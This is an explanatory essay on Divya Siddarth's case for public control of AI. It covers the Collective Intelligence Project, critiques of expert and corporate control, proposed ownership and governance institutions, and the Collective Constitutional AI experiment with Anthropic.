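# Divya Siddarth's case for collective control of AI

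## Siddarth's argument against leaving AI to companies or experts

Divya Siddarth is a political economist and technologist who co-founded and directs the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that designs and tests ways for large groups of people to make decisions about powerful technologies. She holds that ordinary people should help decide what values AI systems have and which of their risks are worth taking. A handful of companies make most of those decisions now, and the usual proposed alternative is to hand them to scientific or government experts, but Siddarth objects to both arrangements. Much of her case appears in texts that she co-wrote or that CIP published without a byline, so not every claim in them should be attributed to her alone.

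Siddarth graduated from Stanford in 2018 with a degree in computational decision analysis. In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, a talk to a conference on democracy, she recalled absorbing Stanford's "techno-solutionism", turning sharply against it, and moving to India, where she worked on social movements. She also argued against centralised data stores and the spread of national technology platforms. She later worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to the staff page of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which she founded with Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at DeepMind. Both then worked for a time at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, where Siddarth led work on AI and democracy. TIME (2024) reported that they set up a programme there for the public to comment on which dangers the institute should test new models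 for. Huang left CIP for the AI company Anthropic in September 2024. Siddarth has been a doctoral student at Oxford since October 2024, according to her Oxford Internet Institute profile.

### Collective intelligence and the values of a model

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) defines collective intelligence as a group's capacity to set shared goals and act on them. *Introducing the Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), its founding whitepaper, counts markets, elections, courts and standards bodies as systems of this kind. The definition is broad enough to include the stock market that finances an AI company. CIP's complaint is that these existing systems handle fast-moving technology badly. In an interview with Fast Forward, Siddarth described collective intelligence more briefly as people having the collective agency to steer AI and use it on their own most pressing problems.

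A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and can then produce a considerate answer or a cruel one with equal fluency. Next, people, or another model working from a written list of principles, compare possible answers and mark the better ones, and developers train the model further to make answers like those more likely. People call the resulting tendencies the model's "values", such as when it refuses a request or whether it takes sides in a political dispute. Company staff ordinarily choose the principles, but in one case Anthropic took a principle about making answers accessible to people with disabilities from a public exercise and added it to the rules for its chatbot.

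### *How AI Fails Us*

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, December 2021) is the fullest early version of the argument. It attacks "actually existing AI", meaning AI as companies then funded and built it. The phrase plays on "actually existing socialism", an old label for socialism in practice rather than in theory. Seven people signed the paper, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the computer scientist Michael Jordan. They write that they disagree on many things and favour different research programmes, but share the belief that technology needs a strong pluralist project.

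Siddarth and her co-authors draw three commitments from the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. The first is competition with humans, since the laboratories define success as matching and then surpassing human abilities. The second is autonomy, the aim of building a machine that works without human input or oversight. The third is centralisation, in which a small group of engineers comes to direct a great deal of capital and many decisions.

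On this account, the other two commitments push laboratories towards centralisation even if nobody there wants it. If a laboratory judges its progress by how much a machine can do alone, every person who helps the machine counts against the achievement. The most impressive result is then one in which vast resources went "inside the box" and very few people took part. The authors give the example of GPT-3, an early large language model. They write that Microsoft put $1 billion into its development through OpenAI in a single year, and that OpenAI had about 150 staff, which comes to nearly $7 million per employee. They add that Soviet investment in 1975, divided by the number of employees at the state planning agency Gosplan, gives roughly the same ratio. They offer no figures or reference for the Soviet side, and describe the wider historical claim as an inference from their "collective knowledge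 of economic history".

Siddarth and her co-authors' main argument is that AI laboratories will fail as central planners did, for two connected reasons. The first is that no central office can gather all the knowledge a planner needs, such as which parts a factory lacks or what a village will eat. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is never written down. For this reason, Soviet planning in practice gave way to decisions made locally. Engineers who try to settle what is fair or useful for everyone lack the same kind of knowledge, and the authors expect them to rely on their own values instead.

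The second reason is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once somebody optimises it. The centre lacks the scattered knowledge, so it picks something it can count. Social media companies counted clicks and time spent, which correlate poorly with whether users are satisfied or will come back. Their algorithms then drove up the count, and outrage proved an effective way to do it. Siddarth and her co-authors use this example to answer readers who would blame capitalism alone. They argue that clicks are a poor proxy even for long-run profit, so some of the fault lies in the habit of turning every question into an optimisation problem.

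The paper bases this argument on the claim that intelligence is a property of groups and cultures more than of single minds. It cites research suggesting that early humans made very slow technical progress until they had institutions for communicating and remembering together. On this view, building a machine to be intelligent alone is the wrong goal. Siddarth repeated the claim about intelligence in her own name in the 2022 talk, but she did not repeat the comparison with Soviet planning.

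The authors instead propose "digital plurality", by which they mean many technologies that complement people and that their users help to shape. Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation, in which they report that more than half of the country's 24 million citizens have taken part. They concede that they have no measure of the combined effect of such projects, and partly blame research programmes in which nobody tried to measure it. The paper's evidence for this remedy is therefore weaker than its evidence for the harms, which it supports with economic data series and citations, because the remedy rests on cases that its advocates picked.

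### The trilemma

By 2023 the argument had changed. CIP's whitepaper begins with "transformative technology", meaning any advance likely to alter society significantly, such as birth control and air travel in the past. It describes three camps, each of which assumes that society must give up one of three goods: progress in what technology can do, public participation, or safety from disproportionate risk. CIP calls this the transformative technology trilemma.

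| Path | Gives up | Gains, according to CIP | Losses, according to CIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration: profit-driven firms lead | Safety | Decentralised decisions; investment in advances such as gene editing | Spreading risks; little public oversight |
| Authoritarian technocracy: a few trusted bodies control the technology | Participation | Attention to risk; perhaps easier coordination in a pandemic | Illegitimacy; the failures of central planning; the injustice of autocracy |
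| Shared stagnation: the public restrains technology | Progress | Shared power; protection of privacy and fairer distribution | Too little investment, for instance in nuclear power and medicines; weak large-scale coordination |

Each path keeps a minimum of the other two goods. Under capitalist acceleration, for instance, people still participate as consumers and investors. CIP aims for a fourth path that secures all three through new institutions that find out what people want and act on it.

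The 2021 paper was mainly about what kind of AI to build, and argued for moving money and talent towards other kinds. The trilemma leaves the kind of technology open and concerns who should make the trade-offs, and on what information. It also counts against some of the earlier paper's allies, since a movement that only held AI back would now count as shared stagnation. When they announced CIP's whitepaper to the effective altruism community, Siddarth, Huang and Wang wrote that good decision-making takes deliberate design, beyond just adding people's input or having "experts make good decisions".

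The trilemma is logically loose. CIP does not show that the three goods must conflict, and presumably thinks they need not, since it believes in a fourth path. Real policies can also fit more than one category. In the whitepaper, CIP classes recent European regulation as shared stagnation, though much of that regulation aims at safety. The trilemma works better as a list of goods to consider when drafting a proposal for governing AI. It cannot establish whether the fourth path exists, which has to be tested by experiment.

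### Firms, planners and the record of 2026

The comparison with Soviet planning is the most vivid part of the 2021 paper but among the weakest. Gosplan planned a whole economy, so shoppers who disliked its choices had nowhere else to go. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell rival products, so customers can leave when one of them misjudges what people want. The lost revenue gives the company some of the scattered information that Soviet planners never received. CIP's own table of gains and losses supports this objection, listing decentralised decisions as a gain of the market path and the failures of central planning as a loss of the technocratic one.

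Part of the argument still holds, because competition pushes firms to serve their customers, and many of the people AI affects are not customers. A translator who loses work to a model cannot punish its maker by switching to another. Goodhart's law also applies without a monopoly, since rivals chasing the same benchmark can all go wrong in the same way. Both problems are serious, but "central planning" is a misleading name for harm to bystanders and a shared habit of measurement.

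Cost is a rival explanation for the centralisation that Siddarth and her co-authors attribute to competition and autonomy. TIME's profile of Siddarth and Huang attributes the concentration to the amount of hardware, data and talent now needed to build AI. If cost is the main cause, choosing friendlier goals would not spread the power around. Two of the systems that Siddarth and her co-authors praise for complementing people suggest the same. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, came from DeepMind, and Copilot, which helps programmers write code, drew on OpenAI's work. DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the three laboratories they criticise.

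*How AI Fails Us* (2021) also called the dominant vision of AI, in which general systems work largely on their own, "unproductive", a judgement that has held up poorly in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). A month earlier OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had mostly worked from a single prompt for each problem.

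Mathematics is admittedly an easy case for such a system. A computer can check a proof line by line, so the measure nearly matches the goal and Goodhart's law has little effect. No such check exists for a fair hiring decision or a good answer to a grieving user. The results also came from two companies, so they don't weaken the worry about concentrated power. If anything, that worry is more pressing when the technology held by a few is productive than when it is wasteful.

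Siddarth and her co-authors made two economic predictions, which have fared differently in 2026. They argued that a focus on replacing workers would hold back productivity and shrink labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Productivity has not obviously suffered. They cited a long decline in its annual growth from 2.8% to 1.3% across nearly all rich countries, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports American growth of 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This proves little because it covers only one country and one year, but it doesn't suggest a further slowdown.

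Labour's share has fallen, as they warned. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest figure in a series that goes back to 1947. On a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

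It is less clear how much of this AI has caused. In the Bureau's series, the share stood at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), so most of the fall came before large language models were in use. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the older causes. According to Fortune (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the gap largely predate the AI boom. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) disagree about recent years, pointing to heavy spending on data centres, whose returns go to shareholders, and to firms that hire less because AI has raised their output. The 2021 paper attributes the problem to automation in general, citing an estimate that it explains 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality,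 and states that the automation of that period did not rely on the tools now called AI. The American figures are consistent with the paper's warning about direction but do not yet show that AI is the cause.

### The case for expert control, and her reply

The best argument for keeping AI in few hands rests on its dangers, and Siddarth helped to state it. *Democratising AI* (2023), which she wrote with Elizabeth Seger and others, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. Wider use can be harmful. The paper gives the example of an AI tool that somebody could easily repurpose to discover new toxins for chemical weapons. One malicious user would be enough, even if most users were careful. Judging the hazard takes specialist knowledge, some of which is unsafe to publish,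 and may have to be done quickly. Siddarth herself told All Tech Is Human, in its *Divya Siddarth profile interview*, that humanity is bad at making wise collective decisions at speed and scale.

A second argument, made in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), is that people might democratically control small, specialised systems, but large language models take so much effort to produce that control over them "can hardly be democratized". The paper compares such models to nuclear power, which only powerful bodies can run. But the comparison also supports democratic control, since legislatures decide whether to build reactors and on what terms, even though few people can operate one.

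The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that existing democratic institutions may be enough. He opposes the demand that more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI. In his view, nothing about AI calls for this extra layer of legitimacy. He argues that it would duplicate existing governance, use resources in ways that produce injustice, create moral oversights of its own, and fail to fix the wrongs that inspire it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions. Himmelreich is not defending company rule, but Siddarth needs to explain what an assembly of citizens adds to a competent regulator who answers to an elected government.

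Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, respond to the charge of duplication with an example. Suppose a legislature requires every generative AI system to watermark its output. It still has not decided that firms may replace their translators with such systems. Laws leave many gaps like this, and whoever fills them exercises power over people who had no say. Wielinga and Buijsman partly concede the objection about resources, since marginalised people often lack the time and money to take part. They suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent those who cannot attend. Noorman and Swierstra (2023), in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, add that AI already affects the democratic processes that Himmelreich would rely on.

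The philosopher Annette Zimmermann objects to the appeal to expertise as well, writing for Publix that good collective decisions about AI need knowledge of people's values as well as technical knowledge. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues examine eight sceptical arguments they consider misconceptions, but acknowledge that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

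In the 2022 talk, Siddarth responds to a common worry among AI safety researchers that a very powerful AI must share human values, but nobody knows what those values are. She agrees that this is hard, but says societies have long had ways of living with the difficulty. Legal codes, contracts, elections and even markets let people fight over values and reach decisions without first agreeing on a single list. "We'll never determine the one utility function for humanity", she says, meaning one formula that ranks every outcome for everyone. In her view nobody has to, because different institutions can settle different questions and reopen them later.

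This is a good answer to anyone who wants experts to find the correct values and build them into AI. It is weaker against Himmelreich, who could accept all of it and still conclude that the work should be left to law and elections. To answer him, Siddarth must also claim that existing institutions are too slow or too coarse for AI. She has some evidence for this. CIP points to how little governments have done about social media after decades, and in the talk she observes that national borders match AI platforms poorly, so the United States or Europe may end up deciding for everyone. However, her example of participation done well, a public process for designing the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, took ten years, which weakens her argument about speed. She admits that such a process can't be used for everything, and looks to technology, including language models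 that summarise and translate people's views, to make it faster.

Siddarth can accommodate the argument from danger because, as *Democratising AI* points out, a public that governs AI may itself choose to restrict access to it. Specialists could then guard and test a dangerous model on terms that the public had set and could change. Whether the public would set those terms well remains in dispute. Wielinga and Buijsman would give people a say even if it improved nothing, because they think those who live under a system are owed a hearing. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which participants could discuss and alter an algorithm's division of goods. Four in five groups changed nothing, yet participants judged the procedure fairer. Siddarth sets a harder test in the All Tech Is Human interview, where she says that her field must "prove repeatedly that collective intelligence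 produces better outcomes than closed development".

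## The institutions she proposes and how her emphasis changed

Siddarth has proposed institutions for all four meanings of "democratising AI": use, development, profits and governance. She, Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe separated these meanings in *Democratising AI* because people who used the phrase for different goals were talking past one another.

Their example of wider development is BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages that over 1,000 volunteers spent a year making. For sharing profits, they describe the Windfall Clause, which would bind a company to give away part of its profits in any year when those profits exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Governance covers decisions about the other three, and people could influence it through referendums or assemblies of members chosen by lot.

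The co-authors put governance first. Wider use, development and profit-sharing can each do harm, so they think each is worth having only if the people it affects would accept it. A note in the paper credits Seger with most of the framework, and Siddarth with the idea for the section on profits and with editing. The framework still suits Siddarth's own proposals, which she sorts under nearly the same headings in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*. She argues there that work on use and development will achieve very little without matching investment in benefits and governance.

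### Ownership, funding and public AI

Many of Siddarth's early proposals concern money and ownership. In her 2022 talk, she argued that AI models are built from other people's books, forum posts and open-source code, and that those people should share in the benefits. A data coalition would represent them as a group when developers want their data. Privacy-preserving methods would let developers learn from the data without seeing the raw records. Few members would have time to judge every request, so she suggests liquid democracy, in which people either vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. A coalition would have more bargaining power over medical records, which patients can withhold and developers can't copy from the web, than over forum posts, which companies have often copied years ago.

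Shared ownership goes further than payment. Siddarth asks whether the people who provide a model's data and corrections could own part of it, though she gives no rule for dividing the shares. *Four Approaches* adds the idea of models owned by the workers in a single sector. An association of translators, say, could own a model built from its members' translations and decide which clients may use it.

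In its whitepaper, the Collective Intelligence Project planned to test companies with capped returns, which pay investors at most a fixed multiple of what they put in. With a cap of ten, a $1 million investment can return at most $10 million. Once the company is on course to pay that much, the investor gains nothing more from a hasty release. The cap therefore weakens one motive for haste, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a vote.

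Public matching funds could give people a vote. Siddarth points to Gitcoin, a platform that uses quadratic funding to share out a common pot. Under this formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual gifts, or (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)². If 100 people give $1 each, the total is $10,000, of which the pot supplies $9,900. If one person gives $100, the total is $100 and the pot adds nothing. The number of supporters therefore affects a project's funding more than their wealth does. Siddarth would open such funds to for-profit companies and attach governance rights to the money, so that the public gained a say in what got built. She thinks venture capital, by contrast, rewards short-term gain and racing. The obvious difficulty is that a fund built on small gifts would have to be enormous before a leading AI company needed it.

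Her proposals for outside scrutiny would not change who owns AI. *Four Approaches* calls for standards bodies with several kinds of stakeholder to oversee independent audits of AI. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023), which Siddarth also signed, proposes an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel. The observatory would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of the systems with the largest effects, and would publish an annual report with scenarios for the next two or three years. It would not own or train models, and governments would decide what to do with its findings.

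*Four Approaches* proposes a fuller form of public AI, an "AI commons" in which public and private money pays for shared computing power, datasets and benchmarks. Public funds would also support open models for health, education and financial literacy. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan describe a small version that already exists, a nonprofit that offers web access to Apertus and other open-source models. They concede that such models lag behind the leading ones, and want countries to pool money and talent as European governments did to build Airbus. A public model would give people an alternative but would not restrict what private companies release.

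### The 2024 roadmap

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) is unsigned, and runs from narrow technical work to wholesale changes in how companies are organised. It has six directions:

1. Adjust models to the stated preferences of a group, and release tools so that communities can do this without the original developer.
2. Bring the public in at more stages, including the tests that decide "whether an AI system gets released at all".
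3. Connect open-source programmers with people who run democratic exercises, since open code gives nobody a say in how its authors develop it.
4. Hold assemblies in five more regions and in more languages, especially where many people do the low-paid work of labelling data.
5. Build AI tools that translate, summarise and help to run discussions, so that complex questions need not go only to small groups.
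6. Try new institutions, such as permanent stakeholder councils inside AI companies, data cooperatives and publicly provided computing power.

The 2022 ownership proposals remain mainly in the sixth direction, where CIP also calls public input "necessary but not sufficient". By then its practical work was largely gathering public input through alignment assemblies with Anthropic, OpenAI, Taiwan's digital ministry and others. CIP explains the narrow focus by describing itself as a research and development lab. It says stronger labour movements are also necessary but does not cover them.

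In October 2024 Siddarth developed the sixth direction for AI companies with Nathan Schneider, a media scholar, and Joal Stein of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP's *Shared Code* proposes a council of experts and ordinary people whose decisions "may or may not be binding". The council could hold a seat on the company's board, as workers' representatives do in Germany. A separate body could hold a golden share, which would let it halt the company if the company broke specified parts of its mission. Employees could also gain votes, as at the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave staff shares with ten times the ordinary voting power. The three authors warn, however, that well-paid employees may not act in the public interest. Once a company has powerful investors, it will also find it hard to hand control to a trust.

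### Three functions of democracy

In *AI + Democracy*, a talk published in December by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Siddarth (2025) describes democracy as a technology for large-scale decisions with three functions. The first is to reconcile values, since people want incompatible things and need a fair way to decide. The second is to gather information that no central authority has. For example, she says that language models make it easy to get round India's restrictions on ultrasound, which exist to prevent the abortion of girls, and that people who test the models elsewhere do not notice. The third, which she thinks may matter most, is to constrain concentrated power. Such power is often fast and efficient, so people tend to see the need for a limit only after it has done harm, when they can no longer impose one. She admits that nobody knows how tight the limit should be.

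Siddarth says public input helps with values and information but is "not that helpful for constraints on power". CIP and its partners ran their exercises voluntarily, and the participants had no leverage over what happened next.

Siddarth had raised the worry about power earlier. She ended the 2022 talk by calling for coalitions to stand against concentrated capital, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024*, a review of that year's work, looked forward to communities that govern AI systems rather than only influence them. Her TED talk from the same period, *How AI and democracy can fix each other*, had a more optimistic emphasis. She argues, according to the published summary, that people need not sacrifice freedom for technological progress, and she tells of a group who helped retrain a model on principles they had written.

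The larger change is in her remedy. In 2022 she wanted to change who owned and funded AI companies. In her 2025 talk she turns to the market and doesn't mention ownership, capped returns or board seats. She argues that people have power mainly as citizens and as buyers whom no seller dominates, and that AI could erode both kinds of power. Personal agents would strengthen people's power as buyers by helping them "choose, negotiate and exit". If a bank's automated system refused somebody a loan, the agent could ask for the reasons, dispute an error and take the application to another lender. Her underlying beliefs have changed much less. She still holds that knowledge is scattered and that different societies should be able to reach different answers.

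She sets three conditions for such agents. They must faithfully represent their users' preferences, including those of people far from the companies that build the agents. People must be able to check the agents with little effort, because, she says, most people do not enjoy taking part in things. And the agents need ways to coordinate, since she expects interactions to grow "exponentially" with the number of agents. The number of possible pairs among *n* agents, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, grows more slowly than that, but it roughly quadruples when the number of agents doubles.

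The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) plans follow both lines. *Democracy and AI* (2025) sets a goal that by 2027 several governments and AI companies will use CIP's public dialogues and model tests when they release, buy or oversee AI systems. A second priority is for agents acting on people's behalf to operate under fiduciary rules, which would require them to put the user's interests first.

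### Who could stop a release

Suppose a company has a new model that gives sound medical advice in English but poor advice in Hindi, and must decide whether to release it worldwide next month. The table applies the proposals to this decision. Siddarth and CIP don't specify many of the institutions' powers, so some entries follow from each institution's general design.

| Arrangement | Who could advise | Who could delay or stop the release |
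|---|---|---|
| Voluntary assembly or survey | Participants | Nobody outside the company |
| Global observatory | Scientists, by informing governments | A government, if its law allows |
| Data coalition | Members or their delegates | Nobody, once the company has the data it needs |
| Matching fund with governance rights | The fund's representatives | The fund, if its rights include a veto or enough votes |
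| Independent audit | Auditors | Auditors, if a law or contract requires a pass |
| Stakeholder council | Council members | The council, if the company has agreed to be bound |
| Council with one board seat | The council's director | A majority of the board |
| Golden share | The body that holds it | That body, if the release breaks a specified commitment |
| Personal agents | Nobody | Nobody; users can leave afterwards |

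Only a few of these arrangements could keep the model from Hindi speakers until it improved, and each requires a law, a contract or a share with special rights. Personal agents come too late to affect this decision, although the threat of losing users might make the company more careful next time.

In late 2026 most of the power to stop such a release lies inside the companies. Anthropic filed to go public in October with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control only if fewer than three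 of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This resembles parts of *Shared Code*, but Schneider, Siddarth and Stein wanted an outside body to hold the golden share and use it as a brake, whereas Anthropic's special share gives its founders general control. They had called the trust a promising early step but doubted that it would withstand pressure from shareholders, which the new structure largely removes. Neither the trust nor the share gives users a vote.

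Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). Such an agreement could delay a very capable model, but it would probably not affect the Hindi case, where the problem is that the model does a job badly.

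Governments can compel AI companies to act. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration has since refused to release information about its framework for testing models. The government therefore has the power to compel that CIP's exercises have lacked, but it has let the public see very little of how it uses that power. This supports Himmelreich's case that reformers should work on existing agencies, but it also gives Siddarth a reason to want public input inside them.

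### Consultation without binding force

A company that asks people what they want but stays free to ignore the answer is arguably doing market research. It learns what will sell and may gain a reputation for listening. Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, favours public consultation, but she gives evidence for this suspicion in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She writes that OpenAI funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and then never built anything to match its reach. Anthropic tested publicly written principles with CIP in 2023, but in January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

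CIP's 2025 review lists Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, among its funders. These ties aren't evidence that CIP has softened a finding, but an organisation that needs companies' cooperation to run its exercises can't easily compel them to act on the results.

In her 2025 position, Siddarth almost entirely concedes the point about force, but not that consultation is only market research. Market researchers ask customers what they would buy, whereas the organisers of a public exercise can also ask people who will never be customers what a company should be allowed to do to them. If the organisers publish the answers, journalists and regulators can compare them with the company's conduct. Landemore similarly argues that a global constitution for AI could gain weight over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, even though no court could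 enforce it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which Ovadya wrote with 13 others, treats the exercise with Anthropic as an initial step towards democratic governance. So far, it has been up to the companies whether further steps follow.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a different criticism. It argues that scholars have focused too much on deliberation and on choosing participants by lot, and should study lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Unlike a group of survey respondents, a trade union or a patients' association still exists a year later and can campaign or sue when a company ignores it. Siddarth's 2022 call for coalitions is closer to this view than her later work on surveys or agents.

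CIP's aim for 2027 offers another way to give the public's answers force. If a health ministry refused to buy any model that failed a publicly written test in Hindi, a company that ignored the test would lose sales to the ministry, whether or not it had agreed to act on the public's answers.

### Agents supplied by the same companies

AI companies already sell personal agents. On December 2, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

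On these terms, agents seem more likely to concentrate power than to spread it. An agent becomes useful by learning its user's habits, contacts and preferences. If users can't take that information to a rival, they have a reason to stay with their supplier, even though the agent was meant to make leaving easier. The supplier also has a conflict of interest whenever the user's choice affects its income, most plainly when the user asks the agent which AI service to subscribe to. If one company supplies both the buyer's and the seller's agents, it may be able to see both sides of the negotiation.

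Siddarth's conditions would catch only some of this. An agent might pass a test of fidelity by predicting its user's opinions accurately and still list its supplier's partners first. An audit would have to examine what the agent recommended and who paid for the recommendation. In the 2024 roadmap, CIP urged great caution and warned that any form of delegation could lead to a loss of agency. The fiduciary rules it now wants would address the conflict of interest directly, but a court or regulator would have to enforce them against the companies.

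Agents could spread power if users could move their data freely and choose a supplier with no stake in the outcome. The public AI she proposed earlier would help, since a cooperative could run agents on an open model with public computing power. Even a loyal agent would do little for the displaced translator, who has no contract with the model's maker to renegotiate or leave.

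## The experiment in which the public wrote a chatbot's principles

Most of the institutions Siddarth has proposed remain untested. The main exception is having ordinary people write the principles from which a chatbot learns its values. In 2023 CIP and Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans for such principles, trained a language model on them, and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own list. This is the only controlled test of any part of her case. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in full in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

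Siddarth designed and led the project with Saffron Huang of CIP and with Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic. She and Huang ran the stage in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. All four then turned the results into a constitution, the written list of principles used in training. Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models.

### From a participant's sentence to a training principle

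The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, though not by race, which its tools did not cover. The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, people had sent in confused or off-topic statements. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than reading about AI and discussing it, so the participants were probably more representative of Americans who already followed the subject than of Americans in general.

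Participants used Polis, open-source software that shows people short statements, records whether they agree, disagree or pass, and groups people by their votes. After voting on 30 statements, participants could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and demands that no list of principles could meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

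Polis divided the voters into two clusters, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. The researchers then scored each statement for "group-aware consensus" by estimating the probability that a random member of each cluster would agree with it and multiplying the two probabilities. If 95% of the larger cluster and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 76% of all voters support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both clusters needed just over 85% agreement in each.

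The researchers chose that cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, not from a theory of how much agreement is enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. They had not adapted the training method, and thought it more likely to work on a text of similar length and density.

One of the accepted statements was "AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities". Participants had submitted two similar statements, one about accessibility and one about understanding disabled people. The researchers merged the three into one sentence, then replaced "AI should be" with "Choose the response that is most", the kind of instruction the training method uses. The result became the fourteenth of 75 principles. The rewording narrowed the demand, because somebody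 who wants accessible AI may be thinking of spoken commands or screen readers, but a principle in this form can only favour one written answer over another.

In this method, Constitutional AI, a grader model compares pairs of answers to prompts and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. When the fourteenth principle applied, training therefore rewarded the chatbot for the kind of answer the grader judged more considerate of disabled people.

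Anthropic trained a comparison model on its own 58 principles, using the same data, settings and random seed. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes both lists in full. They share roughly half their concepts. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Some of its entries are too vague to rule anything out, such as the one that favours the answer with "the most good qualities".

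### How the two models compared

| Test | Public model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The first two rows show no meaningful difference in ability. For the other two rows, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. The Elo ratings summarise those choices on a scale borrowed from chess.

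The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. With a gap of 22 points, raters would prefer the comparison model in about 53% of contests. Huang and colleagues call the gap "only just statistically significant", but they label it harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, then interpret it as a difference in helpfulness. In their summary, they describe the models as equivalent. The public model most likely did very slightly worse on harmlessness.

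The public model showed less social bias than the comparison model on all nine dimensions tested, with particularly large reductions for disability and physical appearance. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a test that describes a situation with too little information and checks whether the model fills the gap with a stereotype. For instance, a question might mention two people, one of them disabled, and ask which one needed help when the text does not say. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's first account of the project, calls the overall difference "clear but small".

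The political test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of American respondents. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model matched every political group less well than the comparison model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The weaker match is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which should not reproduce their politics.

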